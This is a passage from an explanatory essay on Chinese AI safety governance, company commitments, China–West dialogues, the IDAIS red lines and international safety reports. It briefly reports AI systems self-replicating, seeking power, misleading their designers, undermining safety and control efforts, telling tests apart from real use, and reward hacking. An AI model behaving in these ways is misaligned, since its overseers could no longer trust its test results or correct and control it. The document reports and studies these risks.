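None of these steps by itself makes testing for severe risks a condition of registration, but such a condition could still exist. If Ng is right about how flexible the registry is, the CAC could add a question to the self-assessment without a new law, and outsiders might hear about it only from companies.

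Capacity is another obstacle. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued that neither China nor the United States had yet combined the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. A Chinese regulator that wanted a serious biological test of a model would still have to decide who was qualified to design it and who could see the results.

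The regulator could also hold back because it has other priorities. *AI Safety in China* says that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI in a late 2025 report, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Officials who agree with that ranking could endorse everything about deception in Framework 3.0 and still see no reason to make companies test for it this year.

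### Six provinces

Ng and her co-authors also identified six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI, large models or AI development more broadly: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Anhui and Fujian. Beijing acted first, in May 2023. The policies mainly promote development, but some include safety testing, ethics reviews, early warning of risks or supervision before a model's release.

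Ng thought these local policies could foreshadow national ones, because China often tries out a measure locally and adopts it nationally if it seems to work. China does do this, but the pattern is a weak basis for predicting safety rules. Provinces compete to attract AI companies, so the measures most likely to look successful locally are subsidies and cheap computing power. A safety test that works well may give local officials no visible results to show.

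### What companies have promised

Ng did not discuss company promises in the talk, but the spring 2024 report did, and it called companies' internal governance practices "largely a black box". For example, an executive at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, had said that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse noted that nobody outside the company could verify this, and then looked for other signs of effort. They found that Ant employees were the lead authors of an international standard on testing the security of language models. They treated this as partial support for the executive's claim, which is about right, since it shows that Ant did some safety work but doesn't confirm the 20% figure.

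They read developers' technical papers in the same way. DeepSeek described alignment with human values as its ultimate objective, but its DeepSeek-V2 paper did not discuss testing the model's alignment against any safety benchmark. Shanghai AI Lab said a new training method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Its paper did not explain how the lab had measured the improvement.

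The main voluntary commitments came after that report. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish how they would manage severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or release a model. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published similar commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA presented a version with a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation at the World AI Conference in July 2025. DeepSeek did not join this second round. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of commitments on AI agents.

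### Whether companies have kept their promises

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though they acknowledged that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. They also judged that Chinese policy put development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety, and that China's safety work remained far less mature than America's.

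DeepSeek's absence is hard to interpret, because the company may have objected to the new wording or simply skipped a ceremony. Either way, a voluntary system offers no remedy when one of the country's best-known developers stays out.

The same article contains the best counterevidence. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, Ng's employer, published their frontier risk framework, along with the results of testing Chinese and foreign models for severe risks. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that its methods were converging with British and American ones. But the laboratory is state-backed, and its work with Concordia does not show that commercial developers also test for severe risks and publish the results.

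In August 2026 the commercial developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. A delay gives maintainers of the affected software time to fix it before attackers can download the model.

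Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gave nearly the opposite account. It reported that Chinese laboratories were "forging ahead" and tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases. Both accounts can be true, because Z.ai built a model that was good at hacking and then hesitated before releasing it openly.

The delay is better evidence than a signature, because a company that waits can lose users and publicity. But it falls short of Z.ai's promise in Seoul to set out in advance what level of risk would stop a release. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai would do with a more dangerous model, or how long it would wait if a competitor released one first.

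## Her work on China–West dialogue and international scientific reports

A developer that holds back a dangerous model has to worry about what its competitors abroad will do, and Chinese rules can't control that. Much of Ng's work deals with this problem.

### Who was talking in 2024

Concordia AI built a database of China–West dialogues, covering both *Track 1.5* talks, which bring officials and non-officials together, and *Track 2* talks, in which nobody speaks for a government. In their spring 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of which concentrated on frontier safety and governance. China and the United States alone had at least 40 dialogues of all kinds.

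Most of the participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company staff and specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity. A retired general can explain how an accident might turn into a crisis, but probably can't judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge works.

The true number of dialogues may have been higher, since a database could easily miss meetings that some organisers keep quiet. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends keeping secret who said what and, in some cases, who attended.

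### What she proposed

Ng made her most specific proposals in January 2024, in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*, an article in Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai. She thought Chinese and foreign scientists already agreed to some extent that AGI risks were important, and that the next step was probably "concrete action to mitigate risks". China and the United States had recently agreed to hold government talks on AI. Ng saw a "great window of opportunity" for leading developers and safety experts from the two countries to talk as well.

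She suggested that they try to agree on standards for watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise it. They could also learn from each other about having outsiders check large models, through audits or *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

These proposals required little of either side. Neither country would have to slow AI development to agree on a watermark, and both would gain if a Chinese platform could recognise a fake image from an American tool. But a watermark does nothing to prevent loss of control, because it only identifies what a model has produced.

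A month later, Ng, Zhou and Tse made more ambitious proposals in an opinion article for The Diplomat, *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* (2024). They wanted governments to work towards joint measures on frontier risks, and asked whether developers could agree on when to slow or even pause development. They also wanted countries to compare their domestic rules. Two American senators and a group of Chinese legal scholars had made similar proposals, each including a national oversight body, licences and incident reporting. Ng, Zhou and Tse also called for joint safety research and for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, for example by making sure that new models cover those countries' languages.

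They also wrote that "working together is the only way to ensure safe AI", which overstates the case. A government can test the models on its own territory and protect its own power grid whatever other countries do. But it cannot by itself stop a foreign laboratory from publishing the weights of a dangerous model or losing control of one.

### IDAIS and its red lines

Concordia AI counted the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023, as one of the two frontier dialogues. Its conveners were Stuart Russell, Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which Heide co-founded, supports the series and takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

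The meetings usually last a few days. Scientists and governance specialists discuss the risks, sign a joint statement and often present it to people with more power. In Beijing in March 2024, they finished the statement on the first day and took it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. IDAIS, an organiser of the private meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to anything. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. ByteDance's head of research signed in a personal capacity.

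The Beijing meeting produced the best-known result of the series, five "red lines" for AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which also rules out building new systems of similar or greater ability
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
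- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to register the most powerful models and training runs, and they wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if their rules passed an international audit.

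Words like "unduly" and "substantially" need definitions before anyone can test a model against them. The signatories knew this and called for the methods to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of AI crossing the lines. Their later statements suggest that the methods were not ready in time. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' safety and control efforts. At the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London, they described frontier systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and outperformed experts with PhDs on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. On this account, AI had reached or come close to at least three of the five lines in about two years, and the international audit still did not exist.

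The other meetings added proposals for making such limits work. In Venice in September 2024, the participants called AI safety a "global public good". They asked for international agreements and institutions to prepare for emergencies, stronger safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research into how to verify developers' and states' safety claims. In Shanghai, the participants concentrated on deception. They called for red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate the standards, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

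The London meeting turned to misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The full text of its statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Such a compact would provide a rule that also applied to competitors, which was missing when Z.ai delayed releasing its GLM-5.3 weights.

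Ng's role in IDAIS, if she has one, is undocumented. Her Oxford profile mentions Track 2 dialogues but does not name any. She is not listed as a signatory of the first four statements in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, although Tse signed in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, Tse also promoted the Beijing red lines at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where he called for an international testing network to detect when models were approaching them. Ng could have helped with the dialogues without signing anything, but the IDAIS statements are not evidence of her views.

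### What rivals are afraid to reveal

She is, however, a named co-author of *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the idea at the centre of the Venice statement. The paper defines a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is an example, but ocean fish stocks are not, because a fish that one country catches is gone for everyone else. If safety is a public good, companies will probably provide too little of it, since each pays the full cost of its precautions while everyone shares the benefit. Governments can likewise be tempted to rely on other countries' efforts.

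The paper has 16 authors and a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. It also contains an argument against the claim in The Diplomat that cooperation is the only way. According to the paper, a very powerful state may gain so much from safety that it pays for it whether or not others contribute.

The paper also raises a problem with rivals sharing safety research, which is often hard to separate from work on capabilities. RLHF, for example, makes a model follow its users' intentions more closely, which also makes it a better product. A laboratory that explains its alignment methods to a competitor may help that competitor catch up.

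Jeffrey Ding raised the same difficulty in the Sixth Tone article that carried Ng's proposals. He said people in industry might worry that talking about safety would reveal something about their company's capabilities. Guest and colleagues add that a leak could speed up AI development everywhere and spread dangerous knowledge to more groups. They advise organisers to discourage technical details, invite people who will respect that rule, and keep the discussion conceptual. These limits make the meetings safer but less useful to an engineer who needs to know exactly how a test works.

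Of Ng's three topics, this objection applies most to red-teaming, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would reveal that the model could do it, and might show others how. Companies can agree on a watermark without discussing how they trained their models, and can compare audit procedures without sharing the results.

### Talks between governments

Guest and colleagues accept that even a frank conversation among scientists does not bind a state, and they warn participants not to overestimate each other's influence. They think a published statement can still help, because each country may neglect safety if it believes the other will do nothing. Proof that experts on both sides are worried weakens that belief, and with it the zero-sum argument that Ng was questioning, but the reassurance is only partial because governments can ignore their scientists.

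It is also hard to tell when scientists have influenced a government. China's premier, Li Qiang, discussed red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership did not get the phrase from the meeting's statement.

Official talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Ng and her co-authors published their spring report. They had found few details of the agenda, but there were hints that it would include frontier safety. Earlier that year, Concordia AI had warned in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #10* that uncertainty about the topics and participants could hinder the talks.

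In The Diplomat, Ng, Zhou and Tse had hoped to make 2024 a "banner year" for international AI governance, but the results fell well short. In January 2025, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) cited one round of government talks and an agreement to limit the use of AI in control systems for nuclear weapons. The nuclear agreement is important, but it concerns military AI, which the spring report deliberately left out. It did not produce joint measures on the frontier risks that Ng and her co-authors wanted governments to address.

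Wider meetings have had trouble too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes an international session where the United States' working-level representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the proposal in The Diplomat to share AI's benefits, since many governments may have little interest in a safety agreement that offers them nothing else.

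In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel is more practical than anything the 2024 talks produced on frontier AI, but it would mostly help after something had gone wrong. The outside testing Ng proposed is meant to find a dangerous model beforehand.

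### A shared account of alignment

Ng has also contributed to technical work that could give researchers in different countries a common vocabulary. In *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which first appeared in October 2023, Jiaming Ji, Ng and their co-authors give alignment four aims. Two are robustness and interpretability, which Ng had found many Chinese safety researchers working on in 2022. The others are *controllability*, meaning that people can direct a system and step in when necessary, and *ethicality*, meaning that the system respects human values and moral standards.

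These aims can conflict. A perfectly controllable system would obey an owner who wanted to do harm, while a system that refused on ethical grounds would be less controllable.

The survey divides the field into two kinds of work. "Forward alignment" is training a system to be aligned, by having it learn from human feedback and making sure its good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. "Backward alignment" is checking whether the training worked, through safety tests and interpretability research, and governing the system accordingly. Researchers then use the results of these checks in the next round of training. Governance is closest to Ng's usual work, but crediting her with that part would be a guess.

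### The International AI Safety Report

Her role in the *International AI Safety Report* is clearer. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the report, which summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. Ng was in the writing group for the interim edition of May 2024, the first full edition of January 2025 and the second of February 2026. In the latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), that group has 24 people. She is the only member of the whole writing team whose listed employer is based in China.

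Bengio chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. Lead writers and chapter leads organise the work, and the writing team has full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an expert panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives technical feedback, which the writers adopt where they think it appropriate, so no government has a veto. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, including Ng.

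The list of contributors includes China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior advisers. But the companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and no developer from mainland China. In the spring 2024 report, Ng and her co-authors had noticed a similar shortage of company staff in the dialogues.

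The 2026 edition concludes that AI capabilities are still improving quickly, though unevenly, and that evidence of real harm is growing. AI companies found in security analyses that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safety testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

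Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Their own report shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. In February they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, the scientists at the London meeting described systems that did in hours what takes expert teams weeks.

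### Singapore

The work closest to what Ng proposed in 2024 has taken place in Singapore. She contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025. Its outcome document, Bengio and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists her among its 88 authors.

Ng had a larger role in the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which lists her as one of seven writing coordinators and a member of the secretariat. Tse sat on the steering committee, and Oskar Galeev, also of Concordia AI, was one of three lead writers. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in their individual capacities. Ng and her co-authors had found too few scientists and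 company staff in the earlier dialogues.

The contributors agreed on what to study, which is easier than agreeing on what to forbid. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because the number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. A companion report draws on developers' practices for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. Ng had suggested this kind of mutual learning. It also avoids part of Ding's objection, because companies can describe a precaution without describing how they built the model.

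The project does not ensure that companies act. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.
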